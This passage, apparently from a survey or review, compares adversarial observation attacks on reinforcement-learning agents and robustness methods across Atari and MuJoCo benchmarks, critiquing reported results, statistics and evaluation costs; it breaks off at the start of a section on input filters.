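Each score below is an average over five episodes. On Pong, every attack reduced the agent's score to about −21, so the Pong results don't distinguish between the attacks.

| Objective | Optimiser | Qbert | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 13,564 | 634.2 | 15,222 |
| Random noise | – | 14,394 | 459.2 | 14,939 |
| Critic | FGSM | 168.0 | 150.0 | 207.7 |
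| | PGD-10 | 437.0 | 148.4 | 248.2 |
| Deterministic MAD | FGSM | 193.0 | 109.4 | 279.8 |
| | PGD-10 | 412.0 | 140.4 | 416.3 |
| Stochastic MAD | FGSM | 156.0 | 183.0 | 529.3 |
| | PGD-10 | 341.0 | 132.8 | 586.4 |
| Two-stage | FGSM | 47.0 | 80.4 | 455.4 |
| | PGD-10 | 301.0 | 26.6 | 188.3 |

FGSM leaves less reward than PGD-10 in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all four on Qbert. On BeamRider, FGSM leaves less reward with every objective except the two-stage one, where PGD cuts the return from 455 to 188. PGD also makes the two-stage attack stronger on Space Invaders.

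Five episodes is a very small sample. If the published spreads are standard deviations between episodes, as they are in the paper's robot tests, the gap on Qbert is about four standard errors with the critic objective and nearly six with the two-stage objective. The two-stage reversal is a little over three standard errors on BeamRider and under two on Space Invaders. The Space Invaders reversal could be chance, as could most of the other gaps on that game.

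The choice of attack makes little practical difference on Qbert, since even the weaker one removes about 97% of the agent's normal return, enough to show that it is fragile. The reversal still matters because it contradicts the usual assumption that an attack with more steps is at least as strong.

### Why ten steps might do less than one

Qiaoben and colleagues say that PGD is generally stronger than FGSM but don't discuss the agents on which FGSM did better. Possible explanations are a loss that doesn't track the return, PGD steps that don't use the full perturbation budget, and some unreported difference between the two attacks.

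An attack that achieves a higher cross-entropy loss can do less harm to the agent. In the earlier invented example, the agent has Q-values of 5.0 for up, 4.8 for staying put and 1.0 for down. Suppose a crude search ends with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% for these actions, and a better search ends with 5%, 90% and 5%. The better search reaches a loss of 3.0, against 1.2 for the crude one, because it nearly eliminates the preferred action. But the agent now mostly stays put, so its expected value is 4.6, against 3.3 after the crude search.

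The results on DQN agents in the same paper fit this explanation well. With the two-stage objective, switching from FGSM to PGD cut the return from 194 to 14 on Qbert, from 47 to 0 on Space Invaders and from 308 to 7 on BeamRider. With the other three objectives, PGD left the agents with a higher return than FGSM did in five of six comparisons on Space Invaders and BeamRider. The agents and optimisers were the same across objectives, so the extra steps evidently worked when the loss targeted a harmful outcome.

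That can't fully explain the result for A2C on Qbert, where the two-stage attack also gets weaker with PGD and the agent's score rises from 47 to 301. The problem is more likely to be PGD's search against this particular network than a bad harmful policy, because Qiaoben and colleagues trained the harmful policies for A2C and DQN victims in the same way, and PGD cut the DQN agent's score to only 14.

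Step size could explain why one step beat ten. The budget in these tests limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The noise level for the A2C agent on Qbert is 0.006, which appears to mean a root-mean-square change of 0.006 per input value, or about one and a half brightness levels. Under an L2 limit, ten steps of a tenth of the budget reach the edge of the allowed set only if they all point the same way. If every step were at right angles to the others, the attack would end at 32% of the allowed distance, while FGSM can use the full distance in one step. The paper doesn't report PGD's step size, so readers can't check this explanation from the text.

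The norm alone is a poor explanation for why one step beat ten. If FGSM moves along the sign of the gradient and PGD along the gradient itself, then PGD's direction is the better one under an L2 limit when the loss is nearly linear.

The published description also seems to leave something out. Like the cross-entropy between full distributions, KL divergence has a zero gradient at the true frame, so FGSM with the stochastic MAD objective shouldn't be able to change the frame. Yet it cut the Qbert return from 13,564 to 156, while random noise didn't lower it at all. The code must do something extra, such as starting from a slightly shifted frame, and FGSM and PGD may differ in more than their number of steps.

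Recording the final loss and the length of the perturbation for each frame would resolve most of the uncertainty about why one step beat ten. If PGD reaches a better loss than FGSM and the agent still scores higher under PGD, the choice of loss is at fault. A worse loss under PGD would mean the optimiser is at fault.

### Changing the optimiser: ACADIA

In 2022, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, in *ACADIA*, kept the cross-entropy loss and changed how the attacker climbs it. Their three attacks all begin by moving every input value up or down by 2/255 at random. They then take 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is enough distance to cross the allowed range twice. The basic version stops there. The momentum version adds a running total of past gradients,

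$$g_k=\mu\,g_{k-1}+\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1},$$

and follows the sign of $g_k$, which can carry the attack through a shallow dip where plain PGD would stop. The remaining version uses Adam, an optimiser from neural-network training that combines momentum with a separate step size for each input value.

Ali and colleagues tested these attacks on RADIAL-DQN agents, with 100 runs per score. Their baselines included the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slow optimisation method that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of frames on which the attack changed the agent's action.

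| Untargeted attack on RADIAL-DQN | Pong | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.7 (28%) | 0 (47%) | 247 (91%) |
| PGD, 20 steps | −20.9 (99%) | 2.3 (99%) | 17 (99%) |
| ACADIA, basic | −20.9 (99%) | 1 (99%) | 13 (100%) |
| ACADIA, momentum | −20.9 (99%) | 1.6 (100%) | 0 (100%) |
| ACADIA, Adam | −21 (99%) | 1 (100%) | 0 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps | 20.85 (3%) | 252 (3%) | 14,000 (1%) |

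On Pong, the agent looks nearly perfect under a one-step attack and hopeless under a 20-step one, so the Qbert result is no reason to rely on FGSM. On BankHeist, though, FGSM reduces the agent's reward to zero while changing fewer than half of its actions, whereas on Pong it changes more than a quarter of them and does no damage.

Carlini–Wagner uses by far the most steps but is the weakest attack in all three games. It also took about 0.7 seconds per frame against an undefended Pong agent, over 100 times as long as FGSM. It may be weaker partly because it minimises the L2 size of a perturbation, while the other attacks can change every input value by the full 8/255.

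Ali and colleagues claim that ACADIA outperforms PGD, but PGD had already taken nearly every point from these agents, which left ACADIA almost no room to do better. The attack budget was eight times the one RADIAL was trained for. A test at 3/255 or 5/255 would compare the two optimisers better.

The momentum and Adam versions show a clearer advantage in targeted attacks, where Ali and colleagues picked a random action for each frame and tried to make the agent take it. On BankHeist, PGD succeeded on 78% of frames, the momentum version on 90% and the Adam version on 92%. On RoadRunner the figures were 89%, 95% and 96%, and on Pong 72%, 78% and 75%. Forcing random actions is pointless as an attack, but the two-stage attack depends on being able to force a chosen action, so combining the two might work well. Neither paper tested the combination.

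### Comparing whole distributions: DAPGD

In continuous control, an agent picks numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, usually by sampling from a bell curve around its preferred values. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that the usual form of PGD handles this badly. It samples one action from the perturbed observation and one from the true observation, and maximises the squared difference between them. Their attack, DAPGD, maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between the two distributions instead:

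$$-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da.$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical, which makes the distance 0, and it approaches 0 as they move apart. Like KL divergence, this loss has zero gradient at the true observation, so DAPGD starts from a tiny random shift.

Duan and colleagues used TRPO to train agents on three simulated driving tasks: reaching a goal, circling and pressing buttons. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments, with a budget of 0.1 per input value.

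| Attack | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.04 | 42.14 | 9.15 |
| FGSM | 23.06 | 40.89 | 7.48 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 24.64 | 41.39 | 8.45 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 22.96 | 40.89 | 6.97 |
| TPGD, 50 steps | 20.34 | 33.87 | 6.55 |
| DAPGD, 50 steps | 20.07 | 33.35 | 5.93 |
| DAPGD, 100 steps | 19.97 | 33.47 | 5.38 |

One step beats 50 here on all three tasks, and does so again on agents that Duan and colleagues had trained further against 50-step PGD. The steps can't have been too short, because 13 are enough to reach the edge of the budget.

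Sampling noise is a plausible cause. The direction of each PGD step depends on whether the newly sampled action lies above or below the reference action, so some steps undo earlier ones. If every direction were random, 50 steps would typically end about 0.055 from the true observation and 100 steps about 0.078. FGSM, if it uses the whole budget, moves 0.1 in a single step, and either direction shifts the agent's behaviour. Real attacks will be less random than this, but the calculation is consistent with the order in the table, where 100-step PGD only just matches FGSM.

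Switching to a loss without this noise lowers the return far more than doubling the steps does. On Circle, switching from PGD to DAPGD at 50 steps lowers the return by 8, while going from 50 to 100 steps of PGD lowers it by 0.5.

Little of DAPGD's benefit comes from the Bhattacharyya distance itself. TPGD, in its usual form, is PGD with KL divergence as the loss, so it also compares whole distributions and gets most of the same benefit. Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD's reduction in reward is on average 18.67% larger than that of the best baseline. The advantage is 45% on Button, but only about 6% on Goal and 5% on Circle.

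### Perturbations that depend on the past: AAT

In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) train the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) to output each perturbation from the recent history of frames, actions and perturbations, so the attack doesn't compute gradients during the test. AAT looks back over three windows, by default 5, 10 and 20 time steps long.

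The training data are 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks, including FGSM and random noise, perturbed the victim. AAT uses these episodes to learn each perturbation's advantage, which is how much better it serves the attacker than is usual in that state. To limit the effect of extreme estimates on the network, He and colleagues shrink each advantage $A$ to $A/(1+\lambda|A|)$, whose magnitude never exceeds $1/\lambda$. During the attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

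He and colleagues limit the L2 norm of each perturbation to 1.5 on Atari. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing every value of a four-frame input by 1/255 gives a norm of about 0.66, less than half the limit. The limit would also let the attacker turn two input values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. The baselines include the two-stage attack and PA-AD, the learned attack by Sun and colleagues, but not ordinary PGD. These are white-box results for some of the agents, averaged over ten runs.

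| Attack | Breakout, DQN | Breakout, PPO | Pong, DQN | Pong, DQN with adversarial training | Pong, DQN with Zhang and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | −20.3 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | 65.7 | −21.0 | −4.7 | −1.4 |
| Two-stage | 6.4 | 34.3 | −15.3 | – | – |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | −21.0 | −10.2 | −8.2 |

FGSM and AAT look equally strong on the undefended Pong agent, but they are about 26 points apart on the two defended ones. Anyone choosing attacks for a suite should therefore try them on robust agents, because almost any attack defeats a fragile one. AAT isn't always the strongest learned attack. Across three defences and four training algorithms on Pong, it leaves the lowest score in eight of twelve cases, and He and colleagues put its overall lead over earlier reward-based attacks at only about 3%.

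They attribute the gains to the links between successive perturbations. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since the strongest attacker against a fixed, memoryless victim needs only the current state. History could still help in practice, either because four frames don't always reveal the full state of a game or because it makes the generator easier to train. The gains may equally come from the advantage estimates or the training data.

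AAT's effectiveness depends on its training data. On Qbert, where the DQN agent normally scores 17,891, AAT cut the score to 237 when trained on episodes in which FGSM had removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 5,021 when trained on episodes with random perturbations. AAT therefore works best where a simpler attack has already succeeded, which is a serious limitation for testing a robust agent.

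The Qbert table also almost certainly contains a copying error. For all nine attacks and all four victims, the averages for attackers with full access to the victim match, to two decimal places, the averages for attackers without it.

### What another loss adds to a suite

The A2C results allow a direct comparison between adding an optimiser and adding a loss. The table shows the lowest return for the same agents under each of four possible attack suites.

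| Suite | Qbert | Space Invaders | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 with both MAD losses | 341.0 | 132.8 | 416.3 |
| FGSM and PGD-10 with both MAD losses | 156.0 | 109.4 | 279.8 |
| PGD-10 with all four losses | 301.0 | 26.6 | 188.3 |
| FGSM and PGD-10 with all four losses | 47.0 | 26.6 | 188.3 |

Adding FGSM helps most on Qbert and requires one extra gradient per frame for each loss. Adding the critic and two-stage losses helps most on the other two games. An evaluator who has already run PGD with the cross-entropy loss will usually learn more from rerunning it with a loss tied to the return than from tripling the number of steps.

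## Learned attackers in robot-control tasks: from one attack to 2,328

In robot-control tasks, an evaluator can train the attacker directly on the victim's return, which goes further than choosing a loss tied to the return. The usual tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Walker2d is a two-legged walker, and Hopper has one leg. All three earn reward mainly for moving forward. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agent receives 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and outputs six motor commands. On Hopper, it receives 11 numbers and outputs three commands. The usual attack budgets, measured on normalised inputs, are 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

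### The best attack as a control problem

From the attacker's side, a frozen victim is just another part of the physics, which is why Zhang and colleagues could treat the search for the best attack as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker's action is to show the victim $\hat s$, the next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

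The victim's expected return under the best attacker satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The $V(s')$ on the right is the value when the attack continues after this step, whereas the Q-values used in GWC and the critic objective are for an attack that stops after it.

A toy robot shows why this matters. Let $x$ be its tilt, which the controller tries to keep at zero by halving it at every step. The attacker can shift the observed tilt by $\delta$, up to 0.1 either way, so

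$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.5\,(x_t+\delta_t)=0.5\,x_t-0.5\,\delta_t,$$

and the robot falls if the tilt passes 0.08. Shifts of +0.1 and −0.1 change the current action by the same amount, so an attack that maximises the change in the action has no reason to prefer either. If it alternates between them, the tilt never exceeds 0.05. If it uses −0.1 every time, the tilt goes from 0 to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and the robot falls at the third step. An attacker trained on the return has a reason to find the second pattern, because only that one costs the victim any reward.

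The proof shows that a best attacker exists, but training may not find it. A bad learning rate or an unlucky random seed can ruin an attacker's training, as it can any other agent's.

### Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD

Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains only part of the attacker. It watches the frozen victim play and learns a Q-network for it, then uses that network to guide a gradient attack. PPO agents need this because PPO learns the value of whole states and has no Q-values for an attacker to borrow. The network minimises

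$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\text{ near }a_i}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

The left-hand sum makes the value of an action agree with the reward it earned plus the value of what the victim did next. The other sum, the "robust" part, stops the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly, since such jumps would send the attack in useless directions. During the test, the attacker takes gradient steps on the observation to lower $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$, the value in the true state $s$ of the action the victim takes when it sees $\hat s$. Earlier attacks of this kind used $Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$, the value of that action in the false state. Zhang and colleagues found that using the true state instead made the attack more successful.

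The difference can be very large. An ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d had a normal return of 4,619.5, which fell to 4,469.1 under the action-difference attack (the stochastic MAD objective) and to 913.7 under Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa is still partly greedy because its Q-network learns from the victim's own play, so it estimates each action's value as if the attack were about to end.

SA-RL, from a 2021 follow-up by Zhang and others, applies the proof directly. The attacker is a second policy network that receives the true state and outputs the whole perturbation, one number per input value, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. It doesn't use the victim's gradients, so flat gradients can't stall it as they can stall PGD. The difficulty is the number of outputs, which is 11 for Hopper and 111 for the four-legged robot Ant, and would be 28,224 for an Atari screen.

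Sun and colleagues' PA-AD reduces that number because its trained network chooses only the direction in which to push the victim's action, which takes three numbers on Hopper and eight on Ant. But the attack again depends on the victim's gradients.

The algorithm used to train the attacker can matter more than the choice between SA-RL and PA-AD. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trained both attacks with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses old experience. On Walker2d, a PPO agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' robustness penalty normally scored 4,323. Its score fell to 4,101 under the PPO-trained SA-RL attacker and to 293 under the SAC-trained one. On Hopper, the PPO-trained SA-RL attacker was the stronger of the two, reducing an undefended PPO agent's score to 871, compared with 2,828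 under the SAC-trained version.

Nakanishi and colleagues' table includes 20 PPO-based victims, covering five training methods on four tasks. A PPO-trained attacker produced the lowest score for nine of them, a SAC-trained attacker for another nine, and Robust Sarsa for the other two. Random noise and the greedy gradient attacks never produced the lowest score.

### 2,328 attackers for each victim

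The largest published sweep of such attackers is in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), in which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou compared eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each method on each task, they trained 2,328 attackers and ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. They report that earlier work typically used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

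| Attack | Settings varied (number of values) | Attackers | CPU-hours | Minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | Learning rate (6), weight λ of the robust term (6), update speed of the slow copy of the Q-network (4) | 432 | 172 | 24 |
| SA-RL | Two learning rates (5 each), reward for randomness (2), whether to squash outputs into range (2), initial spread of outputs (2) | 600 | 275 | 28 |
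| PA-AD | Two learning rates (6 each), activation function (2), reward for randomness (3), PPO's clipping range (2) | 1,296 | 935 | 43 |

The main text describes each of the 2,328 attackers as a different configuration, but the grids in the appendix contain 144, 200 and 432 combinations of settings, which makes 776 configurations. Three random seeds for each give exactly 2,328 attackers. Andam and colleagues say the attacks are sensitive to these settings but don't report which ones mattered most.

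Each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker trained for 2 million simulated steps, the same as the agent it attacked. Robust Sarsa trained for 1 million, or 200,000 when λ was zero. Testing one agent therefore took about 4.2 billion steps of attacker training, about 2,000 times as many as training the agent.

All 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD attackers learned with PPO. The sweep varies PPO's settings thoroughly but includes no attackers trained with SAC. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, SAC-trained attackers were the strongest against nine of the 20 victims, including four of the five on Walker2d.

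### The eight training methods

All eight methods add something to PPO. Three of them are older:

- SA, Zhang and colleagues' method, penalises the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities.
- Radial, the PPO version of RADIAL, computes PPO's usual loss from pessimistic probabilities. Certified bounds supply the lowest possible probability for each better-than-average action and the highest possible one for each worse-than-average action.
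- WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues, trains the agent to prefer actions that would still earn a good return if the attack continued.

Two combinations, Radial + SA and WocaR-RL + SA, add the SA penalty to the other methods. The remaining three are Andam and colleagues' own. They call them RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The older methods give the robustness term a fixed weight, while RaC sets a target and raises the weight as long as the agent misses it. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial the target is

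$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\;\le\;\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the normal return, $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ the return under the best attacker and $\pi_k$ the policy before the current update. The tolerance η is the share of the return that the designer is willing to lose. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next.

Nobody can compute the left-hand side, so the RaC methods use an upper bound on it. For RaC-SA, the bound's main term is the average change in action probabilities under the worst perturbation, multiplied by $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the multiplier is 20,000 $R_{\max}$, while the discounted return can't exceed 100 $R_{\max}$. A tolerance of 20% would require the average change to stay below 0.001. Few agents are likely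 to meet that limit, so the weight may rise to its preset maximum and stay there. RaC-SA would then be much like SA with a gradually rising weight. Andam and colleagues don't report how the weight changed during training.

### Collapses and changes of rank

Each attack score below presumably comes from the strongest attacker of that type, and the lowest in each row is in bold.

| Task | Method | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
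|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | WocaR-RL | 5,666.4 | 401.4 | **−88.8** | 50.8 |
| | WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786.4 | **4,396.7** | 4,469.4 | 4,458.2 |
| | RaC-Mono | 5,334.7 | **4,670.1** | 4,697.7 | 4,871.7 |
| | Radial | 4,053.8 | **4,028.1** | 4,037.2 | 4,033.1 |
| | Radial + SA | 5,272.0 | **4,613.6** | 4,620.3 | 4,780.0 |
| | RaC-Radial | 5,902.8 | 4,680.6 | **3,727.8** | 4,510.0 |
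| | SA | 4,903.3 | **3,795.7** | 3,940.0 | 3,796.9 |
| | RaC-SA | 4,983.1 | **4,801.8** | 4,818.3 | 4,831.2 |
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | WocaR-RL | 3,317.3 | **595.9** | 761.4 | 727.3 |
| | WocaR-RL + SA | 3,146.6 | **1,150.7** | 1,279.9 | 1,217.7 |
| | RaC-Mono | 2,782.0 | **1,156.8** | 1,216.7 | 1,366.5 |
| | Radial | 3,487.2 | **858.6** | 888.1 | 937.0 |
| | Radial + SA | 2,877.0 | 1,056.6 | **1,053.6** | 1,054.3 |
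| | RaC-Radial | 2,617.1 | 1,525.8 | **1,487.1** | 1,525.0 |
| | SA | 3,555.2 | 1,363.3 | **1,128.5** | 1,140.5 |
| | RaC-SA | 2,275.6 | 1,226.5 | **1,073.8** | 1,111.6 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | WocaR-RL | 6,402.7 | **184.9** | 257.0 | 284.3 |
| | WocaR-RL + SA | 4,799.8 | **4,444.1** | 4,470.0 | 4,465.9 |
| | RaC-Mono | 4,433.8 | 2,666.8 | 3,108.2 | **1,603.3** |
| | Radial | 3,114.0 | **543.3** | 792.3 | 824.4 |
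| | Radial + SA | 4,588.0 | 4,133.6 | 4,117.6 | **3,977.2** |
| | RaC-Radial | 5,585.3 | 4,849.0 | 4,845.1 | **4,644.0** |
| | SA | 6,129.0 | 802.6 | **400.9** | 591.0 |
| | RaC-SA | 5,763.1 | 4,858.4 | **3,865.9** | 4,338.5 |

On Walker2d, the two agents with the highest normal returns do worst under attack. WocaR-RL falls from 6,402.7 to 184.9 and SA from 6,129 to 400.9. Both agents collapse under all three attacks, so even a small suite would have revealed the problem.

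The WocaR-RL collapse is little evidence against the method as Liang and colleagues published it. Nakanishi and colleagues ran WocaR with the extra robustness penalty from the original work, and their Walker2d agent scored at least 3,791 under all their attacks, including the SAC-trained ones, compared with 4,579 normally. Andam and colleagues appear to leave that penalty out of their plain WocaR-RL. They prove an upper limit on the gap between normal and worst-case return that contains both WocaR's term and SA's, so lowering WocaR's term alone can leave the gap large. Adding the SA penalty raises their agent's score to 4,444.1, which makes WocaR-RL + SA the fairer baseline. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono scores 1,418.4 more than plain WocaR-RL but 2,840.8 less than WocaR-RL + SA.

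Changes in rank are harder to detect with one attack. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial beats Radial + SA under Robust Sarsa, 4,680.6 to 4,613.6. But RaC-Radial's lowest score across the attacks is 3,727.8, while Radial + SA's stays at 4,613.6, so RaC-Radial drops from second to seventh of the eight methods. On Walker2d, RaC-SA ranks first under Robust Sarsa and fourth by lowest score. With 1,000 episodes per score, these gaps between individual agents are mostly far larger than sampling noise, although RaC-SA's lead on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa is only 9 points and could be due to chance.

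The scores are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes, so they can hide failures in the worst quarter. RaC-Radial scores 4,849 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002. If each episode earned either about 4,849 or nothing, roughly 22% of them must have earned nothing, and the ordinary average would be about 3,800. The real distribution is surely less simple, but a robot that falls in one episode out of five could get this score.

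### What each type of attacker added

Andam and colleagues don't show how the scores fell as the number of attackers grew, so it's unclear whether 200 attackers would have done almost as well as 2,328. The table does show what each type added.

Robust Sarsa, which takes the least compute, produced the lowest score in 13 of the 24 rows, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three. Adding SA-RL to Robust Sarsa lowers RaC-Radial's lowest score on HalfCheetah by 953 points and RaC-SA's on Walker2d by 993, which causes both of the rank changes above. Adding PA-AD lowers RaC-Mono's on Walker2d by another 1,063 points but doesn't change the order of the eight methods on any task. Robust Sarsa and SA-RL together would therefore have given the same three rankings using 447 CPU-hours per method and task instead of 1,382.

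That could be known only afterwards, and it holds only for PA-AD attackers trained with PPO. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, SAC-trained PA-AD cut a WocaR agent's score on Ant to −637, while no other attack took it below 896.

### RADIAL's robot scores from 2021

Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO on the same three tasks in 2021, using only the action-difference attack. The 2026 scores for Radial are much lower on two of those tasks.

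| Task | 2021, no attack | 2021, action-difference attack | 2026, no attack | 2026, lowest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,724.3 | 4,008.5 (ε = 0.15) | 4,053.8 | 4,028.1 (ε = 0.15) |
| Hopper | 3,737.5 | 3,252.1 (ε = 0.075) | 3,487.2 | 858.6 (ε = 0.075) |
| Walker2d | 5,251.6 | 4,474.7 (ε = 0.075) | 3,114.0 | 543.3 (ε = 0.05) |

Walker2d has the widest gap, from 4,474.7 in 2021 to 543.3 in 2026, even though the 2026 attackers had a smaller budget. The effect of the attack is also hardest to isolate here, because the two agents are so different. Oikarinen and colleagues trained theirs for about 4.1 million steps and against a larger budget, while Andam and colleagues trained a new one for 2 million steps. Without any attack, the new agent earns 3,114, 41% less than the old one. The scores are also calculated differently, as means over 50 episodes in 2021 and as interquartile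 means in 2026.

The comparison is better on Hopper, where the budget is the same and the normal returns are within 7% of each other. The score under attack is still almost four times lower in 2026. Changing the attack can produce a gap of this size on its own. One of Zhang and colleagues' SA agents on Hopper scored 3,443.1 under the action-difference attack and 1,235.8 under Robust Sarsa, with the same weights and budget. Most of the gap for RADIAL on Hopper therefore probably comes from the weak attack in 2021, though retraining must account for some of it. Running Robust Sarsa on the 2021 agents, or the action-difference attack on the 2026 ones, would show how much of the gap comes from the attack and would take little computation.

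On HalfCheetah, the 2026 agent loses less than 1% of its return to the strongest of 2,328 attackers, so RADIAL's result on that task holds up. Oikarinen and colleagues also concluded that HalfCheetah is "naturally robust" at budgets up to 0.075, because an undefended PPO agent kept a return of 5,179.3 out of 5,566. That claim needs a stronger test, because at a budget of 0.15 an undefended PPO agent in Nakanishi and colleagues' study scored 3,821 under the action-difference attack but −128 under SA-RL.

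### How the agents were chosen

Andam and colleagues picked one agent per method and task from a sweep of training settings. They kept the agents with good returns without an attack, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack.

The last two steps use attacks of the same kind as the final test, so the reported scores are somewhat optimistic for every method. The first step may hurt some methods more than others. Agents trained with a weak robustness penalty often play better without an attack, so choosing agents by normal return could favour fragile ones. SA's Walker2d agent fits this pattern, with a very high normal return and almost none of it left under attack. The SA agents that Zhang and colleagues published for the same task and budget had lower normal returns, 4,486.6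 and 4,911.8, but kept 2,076.1 and 2,468.4 under their strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues also searched penalty weights up to 1.0, while Andam and colleagues stopped at 0.1, though the two implementations may scale the penalty differently.

Andam and colleagues had more settings to choose from for RaC-SA and RaC-Radial than for SA or Radial, six times as many if they tried every combination they list. This is partly because they also tried tolerances of 10%, 20% and 50%. In all six cases, the reported agent has the tolerance that did best under Robust Sarsa on that task. With a 20% tolerance everywhere, RaC-SA would score 4,435 instead of 4,801.8 on HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa, and would fall behind Radial + SA.

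These choices matter more than usual because Andam and colleagues developed three of the eight methods, the RaC family, and the leads of those three are mostly small. They conclude that the RaC family is the most robust on every task. The best RaC agent beats the best of the other five by about 4% on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 29% on Hopper, but that agent is RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two. No single RaC method stands out across the three tasks, where RaC-Mono, RaC-Radial and WocaR-RL + SA all have an average rank of third.

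### What the sweep costs

The attacks on the 24 reported agents took about 33,168 CPU-hours. If a CPU-hour means one processor core running for one hour, a 64-core server would need about three weeks. The total excludes the training sweeps and the attacks on agents that Andam and colleagues tested but didn't report. A large laboratory has enough computing power for this, but few academic groups could repeat it for every new method, since each new victim needs its own 2,328 attackers. These victims are also very small, with two layers of 64 units, and attacking an Atari agent would take far more computing time.

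The sweep also uses nearly all of its computation on a single trained agent per method. Zhang and colleagues instead trained ordinary PPO and SA at least 15 times each per task and ran their much smaller suite on every agent, which showed that SA's advantage held for the median agent as well as for the best one. Andam and colleagues trained with three random seeds but report no spread between training runs, so a lead of 4% could easily disappear with retraining. With the computation needed for one full sweep, they could have run all 432 Robust Sarsa attackers on eight agents trained with the same method.

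## A shared test library, and attacks that ignore the defence

Running the same few attacks from the same code makes scores comparable with much less computation than training thousands of attackers for every agent. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents an open-source library for this and a large table of results. IRT SystemX's *ADARO-RL* is another such library. RoAd-RL also tests input filters, which alter each observation before it reaches the policy and leave the policy itself unchanged.

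### What RoAd-RL runs

At each time step, the library passes the observation through an attack, then a filter, then the policy. It has three attacks. FGSM takes one full step, and PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 with an optional random start. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks the input values by their influence on the output and changes only the top two at each iteration. There are seven filters:

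- NormalizeClip forces every reading into the range −1 to 1.
- Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations.
- Median smoothing takes the median of each input value over the last five.
- Gaussian noise adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.
- Feature squeezing rounds each value to one of 16 levels.
- Outlier clipping pulls in values that lie unusually far from the median.
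- The adversarial detector replaces a suspicious observation with the most recent clean one.

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and on Highway, where it drives in traffic using 25. They combined six agents with four attack settings (including none) and eight filter settings (including none) to make 192 configurations. They ran each configuration for 120 episodes at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

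The main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for an agent with no attack and no filter:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}\,J_0}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}J(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

Here $J(\epsilon)$ is the average return at budget $\epsilon$ and $J_0$ is the normal return, so a score of 1 means no loss. If straight lines join the tested budgets, the five returns get weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%. An agent that loses nothing up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75, so the area can hide a complete collapse.

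The library can also compute the conditional value at risk, the average return over, say, the worst 10% of episodes. This would expose occasional failures that the interquartile means of Andam and colleagues could miss. The published results use only the area.

### Filters that did more damage than the attacks

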